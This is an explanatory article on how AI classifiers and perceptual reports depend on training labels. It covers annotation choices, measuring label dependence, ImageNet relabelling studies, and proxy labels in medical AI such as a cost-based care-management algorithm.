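# Auditing AI systems' classifications and perceptual reports for dependence on labels

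## What labels are and what it means for a report to depend on them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, an email or an X-ray, to one category from a fixed list. Most classifiers learn from examples that someone has already sorted. The category name or value attached to an example is its label. Before learning starts, people have decided what the categories will be, what each one covers and who will apply them. Auditors who test for label dependence try to find out how much a model's outputs depend on those decisions and how much they depend on the things the outputs name.

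The same concern arises with models that answer in sentences, such as vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Such a model may state that the dog in a photograph has four legs. That statement is a perceptual report, meaning that it presents its content as read off from an input or, in other cases, from the model's own internal state. But the model may have produced it without using the part of the picture where the legs are.

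### Learning from labelled examples

Google's *Supervised Learning*, a page for beginners, describes the label as the "answer" that a model should predict from an example's other recorded values, its features. During training, the model makes a prediction for each example. The training program measures the gap between the prediction and the label, called the loss, and adjusts the numbers inside the model to shrink it. If a rainfall model predicts 1.15 inches and the label is 0.75, the adjustment moves the prediction towards 0.75. In a classifier, adjustments over many examples produce a rule that divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each category. The decision boundary is the surface where these regions meet.

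Developers then test the model on labelled examples that they held back from training. Accuracy is the share of these examples for which the model's prediction matches the reference label, the one the tester treats as correct. Reference labels usually come from the same process as the training labels, so a model that has learned an eccentric way of labelling will still score well.

### Where people choose

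The first choice is which examples to collect. In Google's example, a century of weather records that covers only July is a poor basis for predicting the weather in January. The next choice is the label set, the list of categories that a dataset or model allows. If the list contains "dog" and "cat" but not "wolf", every wolf must get some other label. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) mentions the question of whether pictures of birds count as birds. It recommends giving annotators (the people who apply the labels) an "unsure" option and room for comments, because their disagreement may be a sign that the list is too short or the instructions are confusing.

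The annotation rule is the definition or instruction that annotators use to assign labels. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) compare two published definitions of "protest". One requires a demonstration of at least three people, and the other at least 50. If about a dozen people gather outside a high school to demand a board member's resignation, that is a protest under the first rule but not the second, and neither rule is in error. Some dataset makers want annotators to apply one such rule strictly, while others want to record what different people believe. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls the first aim prescriptive and the second descriptive, and recommends that dataset makers explicitly choose one.

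The choice of annotators matters more when a question has no universally correct answer. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) contrasts asking whether a text is offensive, which has no such answer, with asking whether an image contains a human face. The way labels are collected, including the layout of the screen, can also affect them. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) use the title phrase for the effect of collection methods on labels and on any model that learns from them.

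Finally, someone has to merge the answers when annotators disagree. Among the hate-speech datasets surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), 48 use a simple majority, 27 use additional annotators, eight use meetings, and nine exclude the disputed items. The choice of method can change the dataset a model learns from, even when the annotators' answers stay the same. Suppose three people judge whether each of 100 posts is hateful, and 20 posts get three votes for hateful, 15 get two, 25 get one, and 40 get none. A majority vote labels 35 posts hateful, while a rule that one vote is enough labels 60. Excluding every disputed post leaves 60 posts, of which 20 are labeled hateful.

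Annotators also disagree for more than one reason. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates differences in what annotators believe the right label is from inconsistency in how they express those beliefs, for instance when they are tired or distracted. A majority vote removes slips of attention, as intended, but it also removes the considered judgments of annotators in the minority.

### Boundaries, names and priors

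An output can depend on labels in three ways, and they call for different tests.

A category's boundary depends on the training labels. If small demonstrations are relabeled as protests and the classifier is retrained, the boundary moves to include them. This holds for any classifier that learns from examples, whether or not it has processed any English.

An output can also depend on the names or definitions of the categories. For a simple image classifier, the names are arbitrary. Exchanging "cat" and "dog" throughout the training data leaves the boundary where it was and only swaps the two words. In a model that has learned from large amounts of text, the names can affect the output because the model has learned associations with those words. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that, given only the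 word "strawberry", will describe strawberries as red, although every strawberry in one well-known collection of sketches is a colourless line drawing. A developer can change the output of such a model by changing a name or definition in the prompt, without retraining.

A perceptual report can depend on a prior instead of the input. A prior is what a model has learned from its training data to expect before it uses the input. Nearly every dog in a training set or in people's writing has four legs, so "four" is a good guess for how many legs a dog in a picture has, even if the model hasn't used the picture.

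These can occur together. A model may have a badly placed boundary for "dog", respond to the word "dog" in the question, and then report four legs because dogs usually have four. Retraining with other labels would expose the boundary problem, and rewording the question might expose the effect of the word. Neither test would necessarily reveal that the leg count came from expectation.

### Why some dependence is unavoidable

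Several different rules can separate the same labelled images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would sort these images perfectly. More test images of the same sort can't show which rule a classifier uses, because all three rules give the same answers on them. Telling the rules apart requires images that break the pattern, such as a star at the top left.

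Nothing in those images makes shape the right answer, although people would call shape the intended rule and location a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being what the label describes. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a network could not infer this difference from the training data, and that data cannot replace assumptions. The assumptions enter through the labels, the selection of examples and the design of the model.

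For one simple family of models the dependence is visible in the algebra. In linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, the prediction for a new input is

z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

where y₁ to yₙ are the training labels. The weights z₁ to zₙ come from the new input and the training inputs alone. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, use this form because it isolates the labels: raise the label of example i by one unit and the prediction moves by exactly zᵢ. A prediction of this kind is a weighted sum of labels, and asking for one that did not depend on them would make no sense.

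Dependence on labels is not a fault in itself, but it misleads when a reader infers something from the output that the labels never recorded. The output "not a protest" is usable by someone who knows about the 50-person threshold, but it misleads someone who is counting small demonstrations. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes the general problem as a gap between a construct, such as socioeconomic status, which can't be observed directly, and the observable data that stand in for it. Using a proxy label, such as the cost of care in place of illness, introduces that gap into the training data. Shortcuts mislead in another way, because the model gives the expected answers until the accompanying feature is missing. With perceptual reports, the problem is how they are worded. "Dogs usually have four legs" and "this dog has four legs" may come from the same computation, but only the second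 suggests to the reader that the answer came from the picture.

### Measuring dependence on labels

Label dependence is how much a model's outputs would differ if the labels, their names or their definitions had been different. For training labels, one can measure this by labeling the same inputs in two ways, L and L′, and training the same kind of model on each version. The measure, D(L, L′), is the share of test inputs on which the two models disagree.

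Some of that disagreement has nothing to do with the labels. Training usually begins from random numbers and takes the examples in random batches, so two runs on identical data produce models that differ on some inputs. The usual term is churn, and *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) defines it as the fraction of test samples to which the two models give different labels. Write D(L, L) for the churn between two runs with labels L. Then

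label dependence = D(L, L′) − D(L, L)

Suppose two runs with L disagree on 40 of 1,000 test images, and a run with L and a run with L′ disagree on 130. The excess is 90 images, or 9 percentage points. A single pair of runs gives an unreliable estimate, so a careful auditor repeats both comparisons and averages the results. It also makes sense to measure how often two runs with L′ disagree, since one labelling may be harder to learn than the other and produce less stable models.

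The accuracies of two classifiers only limit the range of how often they can disagree, so the actual disagreements have to be counted directly. In an example from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), one classifier is 90% accurate and another 91%. They disagree on 1% of inputs if the second gets right everything that the first does, and on 19% if their errors never coincide. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) gives the general maximum, which is the sum of the two error rates, here 10% plus 9%.

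The answer also depends on the choice of L′. Randomly scrambled labels will produce a large figure for almost any model that learns, so an alternative annotation rule that a reasonable person might have used is more informative about the decisions at stake. Meyer and colleagues make this choice explicit by defining a set of datasets that might plausibly have existed, then ask how much the prediction for one input varies across the set. In their illustration, a model proposes a salary of $73,000 for a new employee. If discrimination may have lowered each woman's recorded salary by up to $10,000, the proposal could lie anywhere from $68,000 to $83,000. Treating the men as overpaid instead gives a different set of datasets and possibly a different range. They regard the choice between such framings as normative. Their approach also shows which people's results depend on the labels, which an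 average over all test inputs conceals.

An auditor can test whether a model's labels depend on names and definitions by changing the prompt and leaving the model as it is. Mamaev and colleagues have a language model label the same texts under two competing definitions, then under two wordings of one definition. They call the first disagreement definition sensitivity and the second the paraphrase floor. If the two figures are close, the labels probably follow the concept as the model learned it in earlier training, regardless of the definition in the prompt. Running one prompt repeatedly would not reveal this. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish reliability, which is consistency under identical conditions, from sensitivity, which is how stable results are when a researcher makes other defensible choices.

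### Whether a report tracks its subject

A report tracks a property if it changes when that property changes and stays the same when only other things change. Two rates measure this. The response rate is the share of cases in which the report changes when only the claimed property changes. The stability rate is the share of cases in which the report stays the same when something else changes but the claimed property does not.

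Suppose a test set has 1,000 dog pictures, 990 showing four legs and 10 showing five. A model that always answers "four" is 99% accurate. A second model counts the legs, imperfectly, and is right on 970 of the four-legged dogs and nine of the five-legged ones, so it is 97.9% accurate. Ranking the two by accuracy favors the model whose answer doesn't depend on the number of legs.

Counterfactual inputs, which are inputs altered in one respect to see whether the output changes accordingly, show the difference. Suppose an auditor adds a fifth leg to 100 of the pictures of four-legged dogs and changes nothing else. The constant model answers "four" before and after each change, so its response rate is 0%. The auditor then changes the lawn to a beach, or the brown coat to a white one, without touching the legs. The model still answers "four" every time, so its stability rate is 100%. It would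 give the same answers with no picture at all, so stability alone is little evidence that a model's answers depend on the legs. Response alone is also little evidence, because a model that picked a new random number for each picture would change its answer for nearly every added leg and nearly every change of lawn.

Tracking does not guarantee correctness either. A model that always reported one leg too many would answer "five" for ordinary dogs and "six" for the altered, five-legged ones. Its answers would track the count perfectly but be wrong for every picture, so auditors need to check both tracking and correctness.

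A model can also have a good reason for not changing its answer in response to a picture. Suppose it expects four legs over five by 99 to 1, the proportion in this set of pictures, and the evidence in a blurred photograph favours five by 20 to 1. By the rules of probability, the combined odds are roughly 5 to 1 in favour of four. "Four" is then the sensible answer, even though the photograph lowered the odds. An auditor can distinguish this model from the constant model by making the fifth leg larger and clearer. Strong enough evidence will eventually change this model's answer, but it will never change the constant model's, which does not depend on the picture.

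Auditors with access to a model's internals can also look for the property in its activations, the numbers that a network computes while it processes an input. They can use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from those numbers. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the basic idea and criticises it. A probe might recover the correct leg count from the activations of a model that always answers "four", because information can be present in a network without affecting its output. To test whether the information has an effect, researchers can alter the activations and see whether the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a consistent change as evidence of causal influence, but warns that the alteration may have disturbed other features. Probes also depend on labels, because somebody has to decide what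 counts as a leg and count the legs in the pictures that the probe learns from.

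## ImageNet: how a list of categories and its annotators shaped image classifiers

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted under English nouns. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it contained 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. Its makers also chose 1,000 categories for a yearly competition that began in 2010, and "ImageNet" usually means this smaller set. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) calls accuracy on the smaller set's 50,000 held-out validation images the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition. Several teams have relabelled some or all of those images, which provides unusually good evidence of how the original labelling affected classifiers.

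### How a photograph got its label

The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, with "whippet" below "dog". For the competition, the organisers picked 1,000 sets, none of them an ancestor of another. They drew the first year's list at random and removed obscure categories by hand. In 2011 they added a second task, drawing a box around the object, and changed 321 categories. They dropped "New Zealand beach", among others, because it is hard to say where the box should go. Classifiers trained on the later lists therefore lack that category because it didn't suit a different task.

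*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes the remaining steps. For each category, ImageNet's makers entered its synonyms into several search engines, sometimes adding words for the parent category ("whippet dog") or translating the query. The query fixed the label, so a photograph found by searching for "whippet" either entered the dataset as a whippet or was left out.

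Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw a description of the category, links to Wikipedia and a grid of candidate photographs. They were told to select every photograph that contained an object of that category, even if the scene was cluttered or the object was partly hidden. If a large enough majority selected a photograph, it entered the dataset with that category as its only label.

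The workers judged images against one category at a time and did not know what the other categories were. Someone who sees a terrier next to a description of one terrier breed has little reason to reject the match, and the competition set has 24 terrier breeds.

### What classifiers learned from the procedure

A classifier trained on this set can output only one of the 1,000 names, so it inherits any flaw in the list. The organisers' rule excluded overlaps that WordNet records, but not others. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point to "sunglass" and "sunglasses", "laptop" and "notebook", and "missile" and "projectile, missile" as pairs that look the same. For some pairs that annotators confused, Tsipras and colleagues found no classifier that did much better than chance at telling them apart. The labels in such pairs probably reflect which search returned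 the photograph, and there may be no visible difference to learn.

Tsipras and colleagues also tested the question the workers had answered. For each of 10,000 validation images, ten from each category, they gathered about 14 candidate labels, consisting of ImageNet's label and the top five guesses of ten classifiers. Workers judged each candidate separately, as in the original procedure. For nearly 40% of the images, they selected another label at least as often as ImageNet's. Even when they perceived a single object, they often accepted as many as ten categories for it. Other workers then saw the most popular candidates side by side and chose one for each object. These workers accepted far fewer labels, so how the question was asked had caused some of the confusion.

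More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from at least two categories. In 650 of these, most workers thought the main object was not the one ImageNet's label named. Every classifier tested was roughly 10% less accurate on images with several objects, but the gap almost disappeared when the label of any object in the image counted as correct.

In photographs of several objects, the classifiers gave ImageNet's label more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. Photographs of a pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet, often show a military uniform that viewers find more prominent. A classifier can score well by learning to label such photographs "pickelhaube", which in effect means learning the search term used to find them.

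Beyer and colleagues calculated how often a guesser would match ImageNet's label if it knew every valid label for an image and picked one at random. For "desktop computer" images, it would match 29.9% of the time, because 87% of them also show a monitor and 78% show a keyboard. Two of the best classifiers of the time reached 71.1%. They may have beaten the guesser partly by naming the most prominent object, since a search for "desktop computer" may favour photographs in which the computer stands out. But classifiers also did well on the 650 images in which people found a different object more prominent, which this explanation does not fit.

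### Relabelling the test images

Beyer and colleagues then relabeled the validation set. They took candidate labels from six classifiers, which they had chosen from 19 by comparing the candidates with five experts' labels for 256 images. Where the classifiers all agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without further checks. Five workers judged each of the remaining 24,889 images, seeing up to eight candidates at once and answering yes, no or maybe to each. The researchers combined the answers with a statistical method that estimates each worker's error rate, and for animals they counted the original label as a sixth opinion. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers discarded the other 3,163 images because they ended up with no label.

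Under the new labels, known as ReaL, a prediction is correct if it matches any of the labels for the image. The original ImageNet labels score 90.02% on this measure, so workers had rejected about one in ten of them. Two classifiers trained on ImageNet scored slightly higher, at 90.55% and 90.54%. A gain of one point on the original labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the classifiers, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. This suggests that a growing part of the apparent progress came from matching the old labels more closely. The method is somewhat generous to classifiers, because an error remains if all six classifiers that proposed labels share it, and workers could not choose a label that none of the six had proposed.

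Relabelling test images changes the scores but not the classifiers, so Beyer and colleagues also made a small change to the training data. They removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels disagreed with a strong classifier's predictions, then trained a standard network, ResNet-50, for 900 passes through the data. Its accuracy on the new test labels was 83.3%, against 81.6% with the full training set. The strong classifier had itself learned from ImageNet labels, so this filter could remove inconsistent labels but not a mistake repeated throughout a category.

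### How confident learning finds wrong labels

Checking 50,000 images by hand takes a lot of work, so some auditors use a classifier to choose which labels people should check. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes one such method. It uses the given labels and, for each image, the probabilities that a classifier not trained on that image assigns to every category. The method assumes that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the image's true category. Under this assumption, a leopard can be more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but all leopard photographs are equally likely to be labelled "jaguar".

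Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs labelled "leopard" and 100 labelled "jaguar". The auditor begins by calculating a threshold for each category j:

tⱼ = the average probability of category j over the images labelled j

Say the thresholds are 0.8 for leopard and 0.7 for jaguar. A photograph labelled "leopard" with a jaguar probability of 0.75 exceeds the jaguar threshold, so it counts as a probable jaguar with the wrong label. If its jaguar probability is 0.6, it doesn't count as either animal, although jaguar is the classifier's best guess. An image that exceeds several thresholds counts towards the most probable category. Separate thresholds are necessary because a classifier may be overconfident about some categories, and an auditor who relied on its best guesses would count too many images as mislabelled members of those categories.

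Suppose that 72 of the photographs labelled "leopard" count as leopards and eight as jaguars, while 57 of those labelled "jaguar" count as jaguars and three as leopards. The auditor scales each pair of counts so that it totals 100, the number of photographs with that label. This gives 90 and 10 for "leopard" and 95 and 5 for "jaguar", so an estimated 15 of the 200 labels are wrong. To find them, the auditor subtracts the highest probability of any other category from the probability of the given label for each photograph, and flags the 15 photographs with the lowest results.

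The method sometimes flags a correct label because the picture is unusual, such as a close crop of an old sewing machine. It can also miss errors that follow a pattern. If annotators had labeled every sidewinder a horned viper, a classifier trained on their labels would predict "horned viper" for sidewinders with high confidence, and the method would not flag the wrong labels.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten well-known datasets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The method flagged 5,440 ImageNet images as possibly mislabelled. Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each one and chose the given label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted an error unless at least three workers chose the given label. They found 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. The suggestion could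 mislead workers just as ImageNet's original question had. For example, workers wrongly accepted the suggestion "scorpion" for an image of a camel spider labelled "tick".

Experts examined 1,934 images to find out what the method had missed. They spent an average of 67 seconds on each label, compared with five for the workers. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the others, and Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the error rate for the whole set is closer to 20% than to 6%. This estimate includes images whose given label is right but for which another label is also right. Such images account for 9.1 of the 16 percentage points among unflagged images. Without them, the experts' results imply that roughly 9% of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

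### What happened to the rankings

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 published classifiers on the original and corrected labels. The ranking hardly changed over the whole test set, but it nearly reversed on the 1,428 images for which most workers had agreed on a different label. On those images, NASNet-large ranked first on the original labels with 19.6% accuracy, and the much smaller ResNet-18 ranked last with 6.5%. On the corrected labels, ResNet-18 ranked first with 82.4% and NASNet-large ranked 29th with 66.3%.

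The researchers suggest that larger networks reproduce the dataset's systematic errors more faithfully. They estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if mislabelled images rose from 2.9% to 9% of the test set. A larger network may therefore be the worse choice for someone whose own dataset is badly labelled.

Size cannot be the whole explanation, though. On the corrected labels, one software library's version of ResNet-50 ranks second and another's ranks 28th. AlexNet, the oldest and one of the weakest of the networks, comes last. How the researchers selected the images may also matter. Their own classifier, a ResNet-50, had to have suggested each replacement label, which could favour similar networks. They leave open whether the reversal comes from errors in the training labels, years of tuning on the validation set or something else.

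### Where matters stand in 2026

In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues published ReImageNet, a new labelling of all 50,000 validation images. They trained seven annotators and gave them related categories in groups. Before labelling a category, the annotators studied its photographs and rewrote names and definitions that did not fit. The annotators could also see suggestions from several models. According to the new labels, about 12% of the original ones are wrong. In 8.3% of the images, the original label is wrong but another category on the list applies, and 3.8% contain nothing from the list. In an earlier relabelling of 625 categories, reported in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), about 5% of the images contained nothing from the list.

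In ReImageNet, 33.3% of the images have more than one valid label. Earlier relabellings of ImageNet put the share between 11% and 21.6%, and *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) cites an estimate of 30% from a sample of 1,000. Much of the spread comes from the annotation rule, and without some rule about which objects to label, the share has no definite value. Volkov and colleagues at first had their annotators label every object they could find, but people zoomed in on objects a few dozen pixels wide, and the labels came to depend on how hard each person looked. The annotators are now asked to label only what stands out on first viewing.

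The new labels change some models' scores far more than others'. GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI that accepts images, rises from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, rises from 91.33% to 91.38%. The ranking of the ten models changes in the middle, where EfficientNetV2 falls from third to fifth and SigLIP2 rises from sixth to fourth.

The pattern is clearest in images with a single valid label. Where the old and new labels agree, EVA-02 is right 96.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 80.9%. In the 2,763 images where the labels disagree, GPT-5.4 is right 46.1% of the time and EVA-02 35.6%. One would expect this if EVA-02 had learned the old labellers' habits along with the objects. The evidence is not conclusive, because the annotators saw suggestions that came partly from language models, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these suggestions may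 have influenced the annotators. In an earlier trial, when GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, they accepted its answer about half the time.

Another limit is that the seven annotators are not wildlife specialists and identified species using online resources. *Bugs in the Data* (2022), which rechecked ImageNet's wildlife categories, used 20 expert annotators. Beyer and colleagues had also concluded that further progress on such categories might require experts, after their workers could not resolve many of the remaining disagreements.

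Newer tests also reuse the old labels. ImageNet-Hard has 10,980 images, half of them from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compares that half with ReImageNet and finds that 32% of the 5,464 images it could check have no correct label. When test makers collect images that classifiers get "wrong", they also collect mislabeled images that the classifier got right, so a low score on such a test partly reflects errors in the labels.

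### The "person" categories

The competition set has only three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full ImageNet had 2,832, because WordNet contains nouns for people as well as dogs. Crawford and Paglen report in *Excavating AI* that, as a result, a photograph of a woman smiling in a bikini was labeled "slattern, slut, slovenly woman, trollop", and one of a young man drinking beer was labeled "alcoholic".

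The procedure that works tolerably for whippets goes wrong for categories of people. A photograph can show a man with a beer but not that he is an alcoholic, and a search for "alcoholic" returns whatever pictures people have attached to the word. A model that must choose from a list of such words will apply them to anyone, whether or not the picture supports them. Crawford and Paglen showed this in 2019 with ImageNet Roulette, a website that found faces in uploaded photographs and gave each the closest label. *The world through AI's eye* (Axios, 2019) reported that some people got "woman" or "person", one label was "microeconomist", and many labels were racist.

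That September, ImageNet's makers announced that they would remove about half of the 1.5 million images in the person categories, according to a statement by the two artists in The Art Newspaper (2019). The artists welcomed the removal but doubted that technical corrections would solve the deeper problem. Paglen told Wired (2019) that the makers of such datasets "seem to have had no idea what's in them".

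The ImageNet team's own review, *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), concludes that at most 158 of the 2,832 person categories should remain. It rates them for offensiveness and for imageability, which is how readily a word calls up a picture. Imageability matters for label dependence because an inoffensive category can still have no visible boundary for a classifier to learn. The three of these categories used in the ImageNet competition passed, so the removal did not change the competition set, on which developers train most ImageNet classifiers. The review did not cover photographs filed under pets, household objects and sports, in which people also appear incidentally.

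Even after insults are removed, someone has to decide where the boundaries of the remaining categories lie. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan, 2021) examines this problem for race. Many face datasets use similar lists of racial categories, often to check whether a system works equally well for different groups. Khan compared the datasets by training classifiers on them, since a classifier learns its dataset's way of assigning race. The datasets assigned race in substantially different ways under nominally equivalent category names, and some categories were much less consistent than others. Some ethnic groups were left out of a category because their members did not fit its stereotype. The datasets also contain different faces, so this comparison isolates the effect of the labels less well than relabelling one set of photographs would. Still, an audit's finding of equal accuracy across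 racial groups may depend on which definitions of those groups the auditor used.

### What developers must document

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage their data properly, including its annotation and labelling. It also covers the assumptions that providers make about what their data measure. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the postponement applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter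 III, and Article 10 is in Section 2.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar content) to publish a summary of their training data. The deadline for systems already available is 1 January 2026. If a dataset has labels, the summary must describe the types of labels.

A developer could meet a requirement of this kind by describing ImageNet's labels as "object categories, confirmed by several human annotators." That description is true, but to judge what a classifier learned from the labels, a reader would also need to know that each label came from a search query and that the annotators never saw alternative labels.

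## Medical AI: labels that stand in for illness

Annotators could find many of ImageNet's errors by looking at the photographs again. In medicine, a label may accurately record the wrong quantity, and checking labels one by one will not reveal this. Hospitals and insurers record diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and bills, but they have no single record of how ill a person is. A developer who wants a model to predict illness has to choose one of these records as a proxy label.

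### An algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product. They cite industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

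The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It predicts the patient's total medical spending in the following year, which serves as a risk score. The health system in the study automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked a patient's doctor to consider enrolment if the patient scored above the 55th.

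Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could compare each score with later spending and illness. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Test results also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores.

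The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They compared white patients just above the 97th percentile with Black patients just below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if that patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers assumed, as the health systems did, that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme.

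### Fair by cost, unfair by illness

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the score was calibrated across races, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Here R is the risk score, Y is the outcome and E is the average. The auditor has to choose Y. The algorithm roughly passes if Y is cost, but fails if Y is the number of chronic conditions. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

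Both results are possible because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to reach a doctor even when insured, that Black patients have reason to trust the health system less, and that doctors may treat them differently. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill white patient, and improving its accuracy would not correct this.

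An auditor who had only the billing data would have passed the algorithm. Other audits have the same weakness. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that many common fairness measures rely on the "true" labels in a test set. Researchers often acknowledge that these labels may be biased, but few measure the bias. Recorded crime, for example, depends partly on which groups the police watch most closely, so an audit that checks a policing algorithm against crime records could miss the effect of that scrutiny.

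The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect reference label. It comes from diagnoses in medical records, and people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the real gap was larger than the measured one. The test results provide a partial check because they measure severity more directly, but only for patients who took the tests.

### What other labels would have done

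Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models with the same method, again leaving out race. One predicted total cost, one avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of active chronic conditions. For each model, the table describes the highest-ranked 3% of patients held back from training.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
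|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at finding the patients with the most of whatever it was trained to predict, but the choice of label has a larger effect on who is in the group. Replacing total cost with chronic conditions as the label raises the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 26.7%, so the two lists must differ in at least 12.6% of their places. They probably differ in more, since patients of the same race can also replace one another.

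Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Within the same bands of risk scores, picking patients at random would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected because the new label included health, which the test measured. Still, the result shows how much of the disparity a developer can remove by changing only the label.

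### When an auditor's labels create a disparity

Faulty reference labels can also make a system look unfair when it isn't. In *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, Mishra and Gorana (2021) set out to repeat a US audit in India. The US audit had found that five companies' speech-recognition systems had error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Mishra and Gorana recorded 112 high-school and college students from urban and rural areas, who all spoke English as a second language. They hired freelance transcribers with backgrounds similar to those of annotators at Indian AI companies, and compared the transcripts with the output of systems from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

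The usual measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in the human transcript, and S, D and I are the numbers of words the machine replaced, left out and added. The formula counts every difference from the human transcript as a machine error. Suppose a student says "She go to market" and the machine writes exactly that, but the transcriber writes "She goes to the market". One replaced word and one missing word give an error rate of 2/5, or 40%, although the machine made no mistake.

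The study's urban transcribers corrected the grammar of rural speakers even though their instructions told them not to. The researchers revised the transcripts twice, first undoing corrections and paraphrases, then adding filler words and half-finished words. The systems seemed to perform much worse for rural speakers with the original transcripts, but the difference disappeared with the final ones.

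The sample was small, and the team that cleaned the transcripts also ran the comparison, so a repeat with independent transcribers would be useful. The result also does not show that the US disparity was spurious. But transcribers' habits may vary with the speaker in any such audit. An auditor can check for this by having a second person transcribe a sample from each group.

### When something other than disease predicts the label

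A medical imaging model can learn a shortcut even if the label records the right disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists known shortcuts, including the hospital that took a chest X-ray, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, surgeons' ink marks on skin and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the scanner model strongly predicted whether an image had the label "hip fracture". Some vision-language models answer questions about a chest X-ray without being given one.

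The best-known case concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain between the ribs, so drains are common in X-rays labelled "pneumothorax". A patient with a drain has usually been diagnosed already, so a classifier that relies on drains is least useful for undiagnosed patients, who need it most.

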